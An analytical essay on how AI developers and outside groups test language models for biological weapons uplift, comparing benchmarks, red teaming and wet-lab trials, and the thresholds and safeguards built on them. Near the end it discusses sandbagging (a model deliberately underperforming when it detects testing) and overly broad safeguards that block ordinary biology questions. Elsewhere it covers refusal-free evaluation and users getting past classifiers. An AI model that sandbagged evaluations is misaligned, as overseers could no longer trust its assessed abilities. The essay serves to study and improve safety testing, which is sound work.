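# Testing AI Models for Biological Weapons Uplift: Whether Current Evaluations Are Adequate and What a Thorough Programme Would Require

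## What uplift is and how it is tested

Biological weapons uplift is how much more a person or team can do towards making such a weapon with an AI model than without one. The models are mostly large language models, such as Anthropic's Claude or OpenAI's GPT series, whose training data includes scientific papers and textbooks. Few of them are built for biology, but every safety policy that a leading developer had published by July 2025 mentioned biological risk, according to Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025). Anthropic gives two reasons for prioritising this risk: harm from a virus can spread far beyond its first target, and cheaper, more standardised biotechnology has weakened some of the practical obstacles that used to protect the public.

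Developers therefore test their models before release, sometimes with help from government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Most developers' policies require stronger safeguards once a model reaches certain levels of ability, called capability thresholds, and the tests are meant to show whether it has reached them.

A model can produce alarming text and still give little or no uplift if a motivated reader could find the same material in a library in an afternoon. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) noted that several groups had shown that models would share information relevant to biological threats, but hardly anyone had checked whether it went beyond what people could already get from the internet.

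### What goes into the comparison

In its simplest form, uplift is the performance of people who have the model minus the baseline, which is the performance of comparable people who have the internet and other public tools but not the model. Some evaluators report a ratio instead, and the choice affects how large a result seems. On a ten-point scale, rises from 2 to 4 and from 7 to 9 are both gains of two points, but the first doubles the score while the second increases it by less than a third.

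The baseline for measuring uplift is hard to define. OpenAI let its control group use search engines, online databases, articles and their existing knowledge. In early 2024, this reasonably approximated working without a chatbot. Search engines now return AI-written answers, so unless the organisers block them, a control group on the open internet gets some AI help and the measured uplift is smaller. Comparing each new model with the previous one would also be a problem, because each release might show only a small increase and no single test would measure the total. Anthropic's policy addresses this by setting the baseline for its higher threshold as a world with access only to the best AI models of 2023.

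The choice of participants can shift a trial's result in either direction. Novices may be unable to tell a good answer from a bad one, and experts may gain nothing because they already know the answer. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos 5.1, published with the model in September 2026, reports that in Anthropic's tests, users who knew how to challenge the model tended to catch its errors, while others carried the errors into their plans. A trial on one group is therefore weak evidence about how much the model would help another.

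The choice of task also affects whether a test can detect uplift. An easy task hides uplift because the control group succeeds too. Anthropic ran into this in a 2024 laboratory pilot with eight people and fairly basic procedures, where it saw no uplift but the internet-only participants did surprisingly well at everything. A very hard task also hides uplift because nearly everyone fails, including those using the model. A task that ends in a written answer cannot show what goes wrong at a laboratory bench.

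### Five kinds of test

Evaluators use five main kinds of test. They differ in realism, and cost rises more or less in step with it.

The cheapest tests are question benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers that a computer can mark. Developers in this field most often cite the Virology Capabilities Test, a multiple-choice test with images, created by the biosecurity group SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety. It covers laboratory troubleshooting, which is closer to practical know-how than ordinary exam questions are. Experts averaged about 22% on questions within their own specialities, and Anthropic reported 58% for Mythos 5.1. A benchmark like this takes little time to run, so evaluators can repeat it on every model and follow the trend. It is not strictly an uplift test, because no person takes part. The score can overstate uplift because it doesn't measure whether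 a user would think to ask the right question, or recognise the right answer and manage to act on it. It can also understate uplift, since people can rephrase questions and follow up, and often get more out of a model that way than a fixed list of questions does.

Small differences in these scores mean very little. When Anthropic updated its version of the virology test to suit newer models, Claude Opus 5's score fell from 59% to 55% and Claude Mythos 5's rose from 56% to 59%, reversing their order even though neither model had changed. Anthropic does not regard the shifts as meaningful, which seems right, and is a reason to be wary of rankings based on gaps of three or four points.

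In automated multi-step tasks, the model works as an agent, planning and carrying out a long series of steps on a computer, often with software tools. The result is graded by a program or against a rubric. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic used two long virology tasks that it had developed with outside partners, and treated a score above 0.80 as notable; the model scored 0.81 and 0.87. It also used sequence-modelling tasks from the biotechnology company Dyno Therapeutics, one of which has results from 57 human specialists for comparison. Unlike a quiz, these tests can show whether a model can stay coherent over a long piece of work. Their main weakness is the grading. Anthropic plans to retire one of its older automated tests because it doubts that a good score means the output would work in biology. The marking scheme could reject valid solutions and pass some that would fail in reality.

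In expert red teaming, specialists spend hours or days trying to get dangerous help from the model and rate what it gives them. Anthropic's reviewers used a scale from 0, no more useful than a textbook or a simple web search, to 4, rare insight comparable to a world-leading expert's. The biologists gave Mythos 5.1 a median score of 2, for help that saves an expert meaningful time and fills gaps in neighbouring fields. No expert has yet given any Anthropic model a 4. Red teaming is the best of the cheaper methods for finding out how a model fails. The reviewers found that the model presented guesses as figures, made errors of scale and kept offering the same design however they phrased the question. But each expert has to estimate what someone could have done without the model, and these estimates vary. Of three chemists who rated Mythos 5.1, two placed it level with a knowledgeable specialist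 and one gave it a 0.

Written-planning trials compare people who have the model with a baseline group who don't. The organisers assign participants to the groups at random, everyone writes an answer or a plan, and specialists grade the results, ideally without knowing who had the model. In the trials that Anthropic described in 2025, participants had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, and biodefence experts marked the plans against a detailed rubric. Those with Claude Opus 4 scored much higher than the internet-only group and made substantially fewer critical errors. Because assignment was random, a difference of that size is hard to attribute to anything but the model. However, the trials measure the quality of a document, and Anthropic calls them imperfect proxies because a real attempt also depends on materials, persistence and tacit knowledge, the practical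 know-how that people gain by doing and that written instructions convey poorly.

Wet-lab trials are the most realistic and most expensive kind of test. Participants do laboratory work with or without a model, and the trial measures whether they succeed. Only this kind of trial directly tests whether a model can make up for missing hands-on skill. No responsible organiser would have participants make a weapon, so they do harmless work that requires similar skills, and someone has to argue that the work is similar enough. Trials also take so long to set up and run that developers release newer models in the meantime.

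### Why evaluators remove the refusals

Commercial models decline many requests about dangerous biology, so testing them would confuse what they are able to do with what they refuse to do. Evaluators therefore use a helpful-only model, a version without the training that produces refusals. They do this partly because people find ways around refusals, and someone who stole the model's underlying files could remove them. A company also needs to know what the model can do without safeguards before it can judge how strong those safeguards have to be.

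Anthropic ran its human trials and several of its automated ones on an earlier, "helpful-only" snapshot of Mythos 5.1, with the safeguards removed because refusals would have lowered the scores. It used the finished model for the tests on novel weapons, so the scores in one report do not all come from exactly the same system. The helpful-only version also sometimes refused or underperformed, and Anthropic suspects that some of its habits, including overconfidence, may be more marked than in the released model. Anthropic judged that none of this significantly changed its conclusions.

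Removing refusals is one part of elicitation, the effort to draw out a model's full ability. Elicitation also depends on the prompts, software tools, time and computing budget used. Poor elicitation makes a model look safer than it is, and readers cannot detect this from the score alone.

### Two early trials

Two planning trials from early 2024 illustrate most of these difficulties. Both tested models that are now several generations old, so they are of interest today for their design rather than their conclusions.

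Researchers at RAND, an American policy research organisation, had teams plan a biological attack on paper, some with a language model from the summer of 2023 and some with the internet alone. They found no statistically significant difference between the plans. But they thought it "prudent to monitor future developments", in a line that Anthropic quotes, because the technology was moving so fast.

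OpenAI published its own study the same month. It recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience and 50 people at student level, and gave half of each group GPT-4 as well as the internet. Everyone worked alone, in a supervised session of up to five hours, on five research tasks that the biosecurity consultancy Gryphon Scientific wrote. Graders marked each answer out of ten without seeing which group it came from. When they marked accuracy, participants who missed an early step got no credit for later ones, since in practice the later steps would have been useless.

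Experts with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher on accuracy than experts without it, and the gain for students was 0.25. The gains in completeness were 0.82 for experts and 0.41 for students, though OpenAI suspected that this was partly because models tend to write long answers, while people using a search engine may not write down every detail they find. There was no sign that the model saved time, and none of the differences was statistically significant. On almost every task, more people in the GPT-4 groups reached 8 out of 10, the level OpenAI had chosen as a mark of greater concern, but these differences were not significant either.

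A non-significant result does not show that there was no uplift. With 25 people in each group, a standard comparison has the conventional 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is about 0.8 standard deviations or more, which most fields would call a large effect. OpenAI acknowledged that its study could detect only very large effects, and took the results to mean that GPT-4 *may* help experts find information. The RAND team had concluded from its own null result that models did not increase access at the time. OpenAI's possible explanations for the different conclusions included its larger sample, its different scoring, and RAND's use of teams that worked for much longer.

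The comparison between experts and students is even less reliable. The model appeared to help experts more, but only they had the helpful-only version of GPT-4, so the two groups differed in their tools as well as their training. The students were also more educated and experienced than OpenAI had intended, with a median age of 25, and the company declined to draw strong conclusions from their results. Nobody in the study had a model that could browse the web or run code.

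### Three kinds of user, and the thresholds built on them

How much a model helps depends on the user's skill and resources, and developers' policies distinguish users accordingly. Novices have little or no laboratory experience and lack most of the knowledge, judgement and practical skill they would need. The worry is that a model could supply enough of these to let them make a known weapon, and that there are a great many novices. Trained experts already have the basics, but a model can speed up their work, offer a second opinion and help in neighbouring fields. A well-resourced team, such as a state programme, can hire trained people, so it is short only of the few top specialists who know how to do something new.

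Anthropic's two thresholds correspond to the first and last of these users. Their current wording is in version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July. Anthropic (2026) still listed this as the latest version on 2 December.

CB-1, the threshold for known weapons, covers models with "the ability to significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to create or obtain, and then deploy, chemical or biological weapons "with serious potential for catastrophic damages". Its example of a basic technical background is an undergraduate degree in science or engineering. Someone with such a degree is more capable than the word "novice" might suggest, though a physics graduate may never have worked in a biology laboratory.

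CB-2, the threshold for novel weapons, covers models that can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that is now the main barrier to developing new weapons of this kind. Anthropic explains that a well-resourced team with such a model could do the whole job, from design to deployment, without recruiting "one of a small number of world-leading specialists". According to the footnotes, a small number means hundreds, and a well-resourced team might have millions of dollars and the support of recent PhDs from leading programmes. The weapons in question could do harm on the scale of COVID-19 or worse.

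The footnote on teams determines who a test has to simulate. Anthropic's first threshold of this sort, added in March 2025, referred to "moderately resourced state programs". The current text, revised in May 2026, refers to teams that would be realistic for real-world threat actors, which includes a rich private group as well as a modest government effort.

The other large developers set similar thresholds. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has a High level for models that give novices meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats, measured against the tools available in 2021. Its Critical level is for models that enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or that could complete the whole engineering cycle for a biological threat without human intervention. As of September 2025, Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework has a single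 uplift level in this area, for models that help actors with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm on a severe scale.

The same test result could therefore count differently at different companies. A model that made one good virologist much more dangerous, without replacing the rare specialist that a funded team needs, might reach OpenAI's Critical level but stay below CB-2. OpenAI's definition explicitly covers a model that runs the whole process by itself, while Anthropic's only implies it. None of these definitions quantifies "significant" or "meaningful" help, so evaluators have to decide how much help counts when they set a pass mark.

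### Ruling danger out and establishing it

Some tests are good at showing that a model is not dangerous but poor at showing that it is, and others are the reverse. Which kind a test is depends on how likely a dangerous model is to pass it and how likely a harmless model is to pass it.

Suppose, with invented figures, that 99% of dangerous models and 60% of harmless ones would pass a certain virology quiz. Before the test, an evaluator thinks there is a 10% chance that the model is dangerous. If the model fails, that chance drops below 0.3%, which largely rules out danger, because a dangerous model would hardly ever fail. If it passes, the chance rises only to about 15%, which does not establish danger, because so many harmless models also pass.

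For years, models did worse than virologists on benchmarks of virology questions, so a developer could argue that the models were unlikely to be much use to a would-be attacker. Once models outscored the experts, the benchmarks no longer supported that argument. They didn't show that the models were dangerous either, because a model can score highly and still be no help to a novice in a laboratory. Anthropic was in roughly this position in 2025 with Claude Opus 4. It had not shown that the model would help people with basic scientific training develop biological weapons, but it said it could "no longer confidently rule out" that it would, and turned on stronger safeguards as a precaution.

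A large wet-lab trial is better at showing uplift than at ruling it out. If novices with a model succeeded at difficult laboratory work far more often than novices without one, that would come close to establishing uplift, at least for work of that kind. A null result would be much weaker evidence, particularly if the trial was small, the model was older, or the participants had little practice using it. Testers cannot rule out danger if elicitation is weak, because the model may have failed only for lack of effort on their part. Weak elicitation does far less to undermine a positive result, because the participants benefited anyway.

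The distinction also determines what a company has to prove. Anthropic writes that it is difficult to say with full confidence whether Mythos 5.1 passes CB-1, and treats the model as if it does. Under that rule, a company can act without establishing that a model is dangerous. For CB-2, Anthropic decided that the model does not pass the threshold. It relied on expert judgement, without an agreed score, because its reviewers had observed few new ideas, poor strategic judgement, and mistakes that take real expertise to notice. Anthropic came to the same conclusion about the next model, Mythos 5.2, in November 2026. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with the decision but complained in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) that the company had not made clear what kind of higher number would have changed it.

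## The case that current testing is good enough to act on

Developers defend their present tests by arguing that a test only has to support a decision, usually whether a model needs stronger safeguards, and that this takes much less evidence than proof would. Their argument therefore does not require the tests to measure uplift accurately. A company that cannot rule out danger can apply the safeguards and leave the scientific question open.

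### Deciding on weak evidence

A rough calculation shows why this can be sensible. Safeguards are worth applying when the chance that a model is dangerous, multiplied by the harm they would prevent if it is, exceeds the burden they impose, counting both money and inconvenience to legitimate users. If that burden is 1 unit and the safeguards would prevent 200 units of harm from a dangerous model, they are worth applying once the chance of danger exceeds 1 in 200, or 0.5%.

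In the imaginary virology quiz, a model that fails has less than a 0.3% chance of being dangerous, so the company can release it with ordinary safeguards. A model that passes has about a 15% chance, which is thirty times the break-even point, so ordinary safeguards are not enough. The quiz is a poor way to establish that a model is dangerous, but the company can still use it to decide whether ordinary safeguards will do.

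A much better test might not change the decision. Suppose the company then pays for a wet-lab trial with an 80% chance of detecting real uplift and a 5% chance of a false alarm, and the trial takes months and finds nothing. The chance of danger falls from 15% to a little under 4%. That is still well above 0.5%, so the company should apply the safeguards anyway.

Anthropic reasons similarly about its own programme. For some models that do not advance the frontier, it may leave out expensive work such as uplift trials, because the results would probably not change its assessment. If it already has the safeguards for a threshold, it may also spend less time discussing whether the model has crossed that threshold.

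The figures above are invented, and the conclusion is sensitive to what the safeguards cost and how much harm they prevent, neither of which a biology test measures.

### From Claude Opus 4 to the current models

In May 2025, Anthropic's policy required stronger safeguards for a model unless the company had determined that the model was sufficiently far below the threshold that triggered them. Anthropic had released all its earlier models under AI Safety Level 2, which meant training them to refuse dangerous requests and protecting their weights, the files that make up a model, against opportunistic theft. Level 3 required defences that would hold against sophisticated non-state attackers.

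Claude Opus 4 was the first model Anthropic released under Level 3. Before the release, Anthropic ran planning trials, expert red teaming, long virology tasks, the Virology Capabilities Test, knowledge questions and several tests of laboratory and computational biology. From the results, Anthropic could not rule out that the model had reached the threshold, a forerunner of CB-1, and it called the new safeguards a "precautionary and provisional action".

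One commenter on *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, was confused about how Anthropic distinguished a model that had reached Level 3 from one it was merely treating that way. Both get the same safeguards, but in the second case Anthropic has not claimed that the model reached Level 3, and it has kept the option of relaxing the safeguards if later tests put the model well below the threshold.

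Anthropic was able to be cautious partly because it had prepared safeguards early. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes how the company started work on them when its most recent model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not need them, because it expected that later models might. A developer with nothing ready would have had to respond to an inconclusive test by either delaying an important product or releasing it under the old safeguards.

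OpenAI made the same argument two months later about ChatGPT agent, a product that can take actions on a user's behalf. It treated the product as having High biological capability while acknowledging that it lacked "definitive evidence that this model could meaningfully help a novice" to cause severe harm. OpenAI then did the same with the reasoning version of GPT-5. Fortune (2025) quoted a more confident defence from inside the company, though the formal decision did not depend on it being right. According to this defence, models in 2024 might have offered only what a search could find, but this was "definitely not true today".

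The developers' wording has since become firmer. Anthropic adopted a new version of its policy in February 2026. According to *Section 2*, an unofficial online summary of the tests on Claude Mythos Preview, the new version focuses less on ruling thresholds in or out and more on the overall level of risk. The summary describes Mythos Preview, the first model assessed under the new version, as having likely crossed CB-1. In June, Anthropic treated Claude Mythos 5 as having CB-1 abilities, and it later treated Claude Opus 5 the same way.

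The system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are one model with two levels of safeguards, is slightly inconsistent about how sure Anthropic is. In the executive summary, Anthropic writes "we judge that the model has CB-1 capabilities". The detailed section, which is the better guide to the evidence, concludes from the tests only that the model's capabilities "may cross" the threshold. OpenAI's language has moved in the same direction. In a passage quoted in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), OpenAI "determined" that its November 2026 models meet the High threshold for biology and chemistry.

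The safeguards would be the same either way, but this matters to anyone who takes the CB-1 label as a measurement. CB-1 status began as an admission of uncertainty, and in Anthropic's detailed text it still is one.

Anthropic kept this arrangement for the next release. According to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable 5.2 has strong biology safeguards and is available to everyone. Organisations doing biomedical research can apply for Mythos 5.2, the same underlying model with fewer restrictions.

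### What Anthropic tests

For the 5.1 models, Anthropic combined automated tests with red teaming by experts and non-experts. Three of the automated tests covered known biological weapons, and the two sequence-modelling tasks are relevant to whether the models could help expert teams. A separate planning exercise paired biologists with specialists in using language models and gave them a defensive problem in agriculture.

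Anthropic lists uplift trials among its methods, but the results it reports for this model from human participants come from the red teaming and the planning exercise. Neither included a group working without the model, so participants could only estimate what they would have managed alone.

The automated tests for known weapons each have a mark above which Anthropic considers the result notable or concerning.

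| Automated test | Mark | Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Long virology task 1 | above 0.80 | 0.81 |
| Long virology task 2 | above 0.80 | 0.87 |
| Virology Capabilities Test | 0.221, the expert average | 0.58 |
| Older DNA-design test | all criteria met in 10 of 10 cases | 1 of 10 cases |

These results are enough to support the decision Anthropic made. The model passed three of the four marks, and the company was already treating its weaker predecessors as having CB-1 abilities. It would very likely have kept the safeguards even if the model had scored 0.79 on the first virology task.

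They are less useful for anything else. A mark of 0.221 on the Virology Capabilities Test made sense when models were approaching the experts' average. Mythos 5.1 scores more than two and a half times that, so the mark no longer distinguishes between leading models. The only result below its mark comes from the DNA-design test, which Anthropic distrusts and plans to retire. Retiring it seems right, since a low score on an unreliable test is poor reassurance. But the remaining automated tests for known weapons will then all produce the same result for every new model this strong, unless Anthropic makes them harder or adds others.

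Anthropic calls these tests necessary but not sufficient for models of this class, and uses the red teamers' reports to fill in what they miss. For example, time-limited tasks with a fixed goal may not detect a general improvement that makes all biological research faster. Combining methods is the strongest part of the developers' case, because several imperfect methods can together justify a precaution that none would justify alone, if they fail in different ways. The automated tests and the red teaming are fairly independent, because a flawed marking scheme does not affect an expert's opinion. But both have the weakness that nobody has to carry out the work in a laboratory.

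### The newer tests at OpenAI

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) divides its biology tests into those used to assess the High threshold, those used to assess the Critical threshold, and those that are only informational, which makes it clearer which results could trigger a decision. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), published in October for a life sciences model, includes OpenAI's regular tests of laboratory protocols, troubleshooting and general knowledge about biological risk. It also lists several prediction tasks, including one on the protein shell of a harmless virus used in gene therapy. Anthropic runs a similar task.

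By Mowshowitz's reading of the card, GPT-6.2 did slightly worse than its predecessor on the High-level biology tests and slightly better on the Critical-level ones. Outside results were similarly mixed. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gives the larger of the two GPT-6.2 models about 61% on the Virology Capabilities Test, about three points more than GPT-6 Astra. The model scored about the same on an updated version that is harder to answer by shortcuts, which is some evidence that the original score did not come only from test-taking skill. It improved modestly on a test about human pathogens and did worse on molecular biology and on a test of highly specialised knowledge. SecureBio saw no distinct step up in ability, and a few points in either direction make no difference for a model already rated High.

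OpenAI also tried some new methods. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, reproduced its descriptions of four of them:

- Bio-Probe asks the model to estimate the probability that an experiment will support a given hypothesis. OpenAI collected 21 unpublished results from seven academics for it.
- EUREKA-Bench asks for new methods of prediction in computational biology. Graders score the novelty of the method separately from its accuracy.
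- A simulated laboratory, run by Sequitur Research, gives the model a project that would take weeks, using harmless organisms. The model has to design the experiment, operate the instruments, recover from mistakes and interpret the data with no further guidance.
- In a red-teaming pilot, two leading experts in pandemic science used short, open-ended prompts on a version without safeguards, to imitate someone without specialist knowledge looking for dangerous ideas.

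Bio-Probe's great advantage is that the model cannot have memorised the answers, because nobody had published them. But it has only 21 results, so a few lucky estimates could shift the score considerably. The simulated laboratory is closer to practical work than any quiz, but it includes only the mishaps its designers thought of, and it assumes an advanced, well-equipped facility. OpenAI has not yet set a level at which the result would count as concerning uplift, so the test can inform a judgement but cannot yet trigger a safeguard.

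The two experts found the model weak at open-ended ideas about biological threats. It struggled to combine known concepts into anything creative or novel. OpenAI withheld the details because publishing them could draw attention to harmful ideas. That is a good reason, but it means outsiders have to take the finding on trust. Because the model was tested with minimal prompting, the result is evidence of what it offers someone who hardly knows what to ask, but little evidence of what a determined specialist could extract.

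Both companies already apply their safeguards for known threats as a precaution. These tests address whether their models have reached the next threshold, which is still undecided.

### When the answer is no

The precautionary argument justifies adding safeguards, but not going without them. If a company can't tell whether its model is dangerous and applies the stronger safeguards anyway, a weak test does little damage. But if it decides that the model has not crossed the threshold and goes without those safeguards, it is relying on the test to have detected any danger. If the test missed something, a dangerous model is left with too little protection.

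Anthropic is in this second position with CB-2. It has judged, "with some uncertainty", that Mythos 5.1 falls short. In June, it had already called the same judgement about Mythos 5 much less clear than for earlier models. Under the rule it applied to Opus 4, the question would have been whether the model was sufficiently far below the threshold, and it is hard to see how a company could answer yes while calling its judgement unclear. Anthropic has since changed its policy, so the finding does not breach the current one. But its 2025 argument does not support the CB-2 finding and, if anything, counts against it.

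Weak elicitation is a particular problem for a negative finding like this one. Anthropic writes that getting the most scientific help from its models remains difficult and error-prone, even for expert researchers who have used them extensively. It also found that better prompts and tools reduced the model's weaknesses somewhat, but that the gaps in ideas and knowledge persisted despite sustained effort. This is a reasonable answer, but it is the developer's own assessment, and MCNAIR, which reviewed the finding from outside, has asked for new tests and an independent assessment.

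The company still gave Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 broader safeguards than its weaker models, restricting access to some dual-use biology, meaning research that could serve either medicine or weapons. Whether a model is judged to have crossed the threshold therefore matters less than it may seem, because a developer can respond to partial evidence with partial safeguards. This is probably the best available defence of the CB-2 decision, but it only supports the safeguards, and the finding still needs its own evidence.

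OpenAI has the same difficulty with its Critical threshold. Mowshowitz doubted that GPT-6.2 had reached it but was not confident. He also worried about sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms on a test, because OpenAI had reported more signs than before that the larger model could recognise when it was being tested. His concern was general, and he had no particular evidence of sandbagging in the biology results. Sandbagging would not change the High rating, which OpenAI has already given, but it could hide the abilities that the Critical tests are meant to detect.

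### Whether the safeguards work

The calculation in favour of precaution assumed that safeguards prevent all of the harm. If they prevent only half of it, the danger must be twice as likely to justify them, and the other half of the harm remains whether or not the company adopts them.

For models with CB-1 status, Anthropic uses classifiers, separate systems that monitor conversations as they happen and block dangerous ones. It also controls who gets exemptions, pays outsiders to report ways past its defences, and protects the weights from theft. With these measures in place, it considers the catastrophic risk "low, but still not negligible".

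The remaining risk depends on the size of the uplift as well as the strength of the safeguards. If one attempt in a hundred gets past the safeguards, and a new model makes each of those attempts three times as likely to end in a weapon, the remaining risk triples, even though both models have the same CB-1 label and safeguards. A test that can only return "cannot rule it out" would miss the change. Precaution is enough to decide whether to have safeguards, but not whether last year's are strong enough for this year's model.

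SecureBio's work on GPT-6.2 shows why the safeguards need testing too. OpenAI had two layers of protection, the classifiers and the model's own training to refuse. When SecureBio tested an early version with the classifiers off, the model refused only about 2% of the requests on one benchmark of dangerous tasks, while earlier models had refused all of them under the same condition. The versions with full safeguards blocked every request throughout, so the classifiers were blocking the requests that the model itself no longer refused. SecureBio reported this to OpenAI before release, and OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused everything on the benchmark even without the classifiers.

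This is a success for current testing, and SecureBio delivered its preliminary findings only four days after it first got access. The case also shows that a High rating is not evidence that the protections attached to it are working. The second layer matters because users sometimes find ways past classifiers, and because developers may switch them off for trusted customers.

One company's precautions also have no effect on another company's models. A developer that publishes its model's weights cannot make users run a classifier, so its choice is closer to releasing the model or withholding it. Either choice would then have serious consequences if wrong, and a test that merely fails to rule out danger gives much less guidance.

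### The cost to legitimate biologists

Safeguards most burden biologists whose work resembles what the classifiers are designed to detect. Anthropic tuned Fable 5's safeguards conservatively at launch, accepting that they would sometimes catch harmless requests. They triggered in under 5% of sessions. That figure covers all users, most of whom presumably never ask about virology, so the rate for a working virologist is likely to be far higher. Mowshowitz complained in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that a "(sometimes comically) broad range" of biology questions made the system switch users to an older model, Opus 4.8.

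If broad safeguards do 10 units of harm in the earlier calculation where narrow ones do 1, because they slow down vaccine research or drive scientists to less careful developers, the break-even chance of danger rises from 0.5% to 5%. The wet-lab trial that lowered the chance to just under 4% was a waste of money if the safeguards are narrow, but if they are broad, it means the company can leave them off. Precise tests are therefore worth more as safeguards get broader, and the safeguards on the leading models have been getting broader.

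Better tests could also make the safeguards narrower. If a developer knew which kinds of help give a novice real uplift, it could block those and allow the rest. A score on a general virology quiz is of little use for this, because the quiz covers ordinary laboratory troubleshooting that thousands of researchers need every day.

For now, Anthropic gets round the problem mainly by vetting people. Its Life Sciences Verification Program, which had recently been expanded when 5.2 launched, lets approved organisations use Mythos with fewer biology restrictions. This spares many biologists the false alarms, but it also means that Anthropic relaxes part of the precaution for these users because it is confident in who they are. The size of that risk depends on how much uplift the unrestricted model gives, a question Anthropic could leave open under the precautionary argument.

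## The case that testing is feasible but under-resourced

Some people who build biological tests think evaluators could answer this question and most of the others that precaution leaves open. They believe good tests of misuse are possible, and that progress is slow because too few people are building them.

### Working backwards from a convincing result

Luca Righetti, who later helped run the largest published wet-lab trial, made an early version of this argument in 2024. He imagined the head of an AI company who wants to know whether a new model is dangerous. The model does well on a biology exam, but critics point out that anyone could have looked up the answers. The company commissions questions that a search engine can't answer, and the model passes those too. The critics then object that knowing facts is different from fixing an experiment that has gone wrong. If the model is also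 good at troubleshooting, they can say that a layperson wouldn't know what to ask it, or would lack the practical skill to follow its advice.

Each of these objections is reasonable, so the sequence could continue indefinitely, and whenever a model passes a test, the only conclusion is that the company needs a harder one. Righetti feared that by 2025 or 2026, models might match experts on every test then available, while many decision-makers would still find the evidence too weak to justify expensive measures such as securing a model's weights or pausing development.

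Righetti proposed first deciding what result would convince a sceptic, then designing a test that could produce it. His example was a large randomised trial in which non-experts try to make a relatively harmless virus from start to finish, half with an AI mentor and half with only the internet. Each would get $50,000, about three months and a secure laboratory fitted out like one in a garage, and would have to do everything without other help. He accepted that this exact test might be impractical or unethical, but thought that cutting back an ideal test would work better than making easy ones gradually harder.

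Righetti's forecast was about half right. By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model was outscoring 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, and the benchmarks could no longer rule out much risk. But developers added safeguards without waiting for convincing evidence, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4. His argument therefore matters most where precaution has serious drawbacks, for example when a company is deciding whether to publish a model's weights.

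Starting from the ideal test still leaves some disputes. Righetti himself wondered whether a 5% success rate would be frightening enough to act on, or if it would take 50%. If the internet-only group also did well, the result would be alarming but would show no uplift.

### What the first large trial cost

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, including Righetti, 2026) describes a trial that partly met Righetti's ideal. In the summer of 2025, 153 novices spent up to 39 four-hour sessions on five basic laboratory tasks with low-risk materials. About half had AI models as well as the internet. The groups did not differ significantly on the main measure, but the trial showed that a small organisation could run a randomised study of this size in a working laboratory.

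In a February 2026 post for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, Righetti put the cost of the trial at $1.9 million. That is less than the reputation of wet-lab trials would suggest, and it falls between the costs of two leading benchmarks. He estimated $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test and gave $2.9 million for LAB-Bench, a large set of questions about biology research.

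A developer can rerun a benchmark on each new model for very little, while repeating a trial means recruiting people again. Righetti argues that much of a benchmark's value lies in showing that models fall short of experts, and that most benchmarks lose that value within months, when the models catch up. The costs of the two kinds of test would then be closer when spread over their useful lives. This is a good point about using benchmarks to rule out danger, but it understates their value for tracking trends. SecureBio was still using the Virology Capabilities Test on GPT-6.2 in late 2026, long after models had overtaken the experts.

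The trial cost about $12,400 per participant. According to Righetti, most of that cost was fixed, and it is easy to give participants another model once they are in place. That is true if everyone in the AI group can choose freely among the models, as they could in this trial. But a trial meant to find out which of two models helps more would need a separate group for each.

The $1.9 million also paid for a more limited test than the one Righetti imagined in 2024. The organisers provided an equipped laboratory and an inventory of materials, and the participants worked on separate tasks rather than one complete project. Hong and colleagues warn against concluding that the participants could have set up a laboratory or completed a whole project by themselves. Giving each of the 153 participants the $50,000 allowance in Righetti's design would have cost $7.65 million, four times the cost of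 the entire trial. The published price is therefore for a good test of laboratory skills, and a test that would satisfy most sceptics would probably cost considerably more.

Even for laboratory skills, the trial turned out to be too small. The organisers had planned for about 19% of the internet-only group and 40% of the AI group to complete the three core tasks, but only about 6% of all participants did. Hong and colleagues calculate that so few successes left them with roughly a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. They suggest that future studies may need larger pilots to gauge how hard the tasks are, or more time for participants to finish.

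Stricter standards of evidence would raise the cost further. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends a significance level of 0.005 for new causal claims, a tenth of the conventional 0.05. At that level, a trial needs more participants to have the same chance of detecting the same effect.

### Whether the shortage is of staff or money

Righetti concluded that the main barrier to more trials is a shortage of skilled staff, especially people with operations skills, and that cost matters less. The trial took the full attention of a team of four for over a year, although participants spent only eight weeks in the laboratory. The team had to design and pilot the tasks, get ethics approval and recruit 153 people who could come in five days a week. Righetti expects later trials to go faster because much of this work is now familiar.

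Hong and colleagues' methods show why operations staff matter so much. The two groups worked in separate spaces, in morning and afternoon sessions. The organisers supplied laptops and phones, and for the internet-only group they blocked chatbots and AI-written answers in search engines. Two coordinators collected and shuffled the samples so that the scientists judging them could not tell who had used AI. A mistake in any of this could have spoiled the comparison after months of work. The precautions seem to have worked well. In the exit survey, only four of the 76 people in the internet-only group reported using AI tools for help, and leaving them out changed none of the conclusions.

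Righetti is not a neutral judge of the shortage, because he had worked on the trial and his post encouraged readers to apply for jobs at the nonprofit that ran it. But very few people have organised a study like this, so his experience counts for a good deal. His conclusion also fits the trial's price of $1.9 million. Any leading developer could pay for several such trials, so lack of money alone is unlikely to explain why there has been only one of this size.

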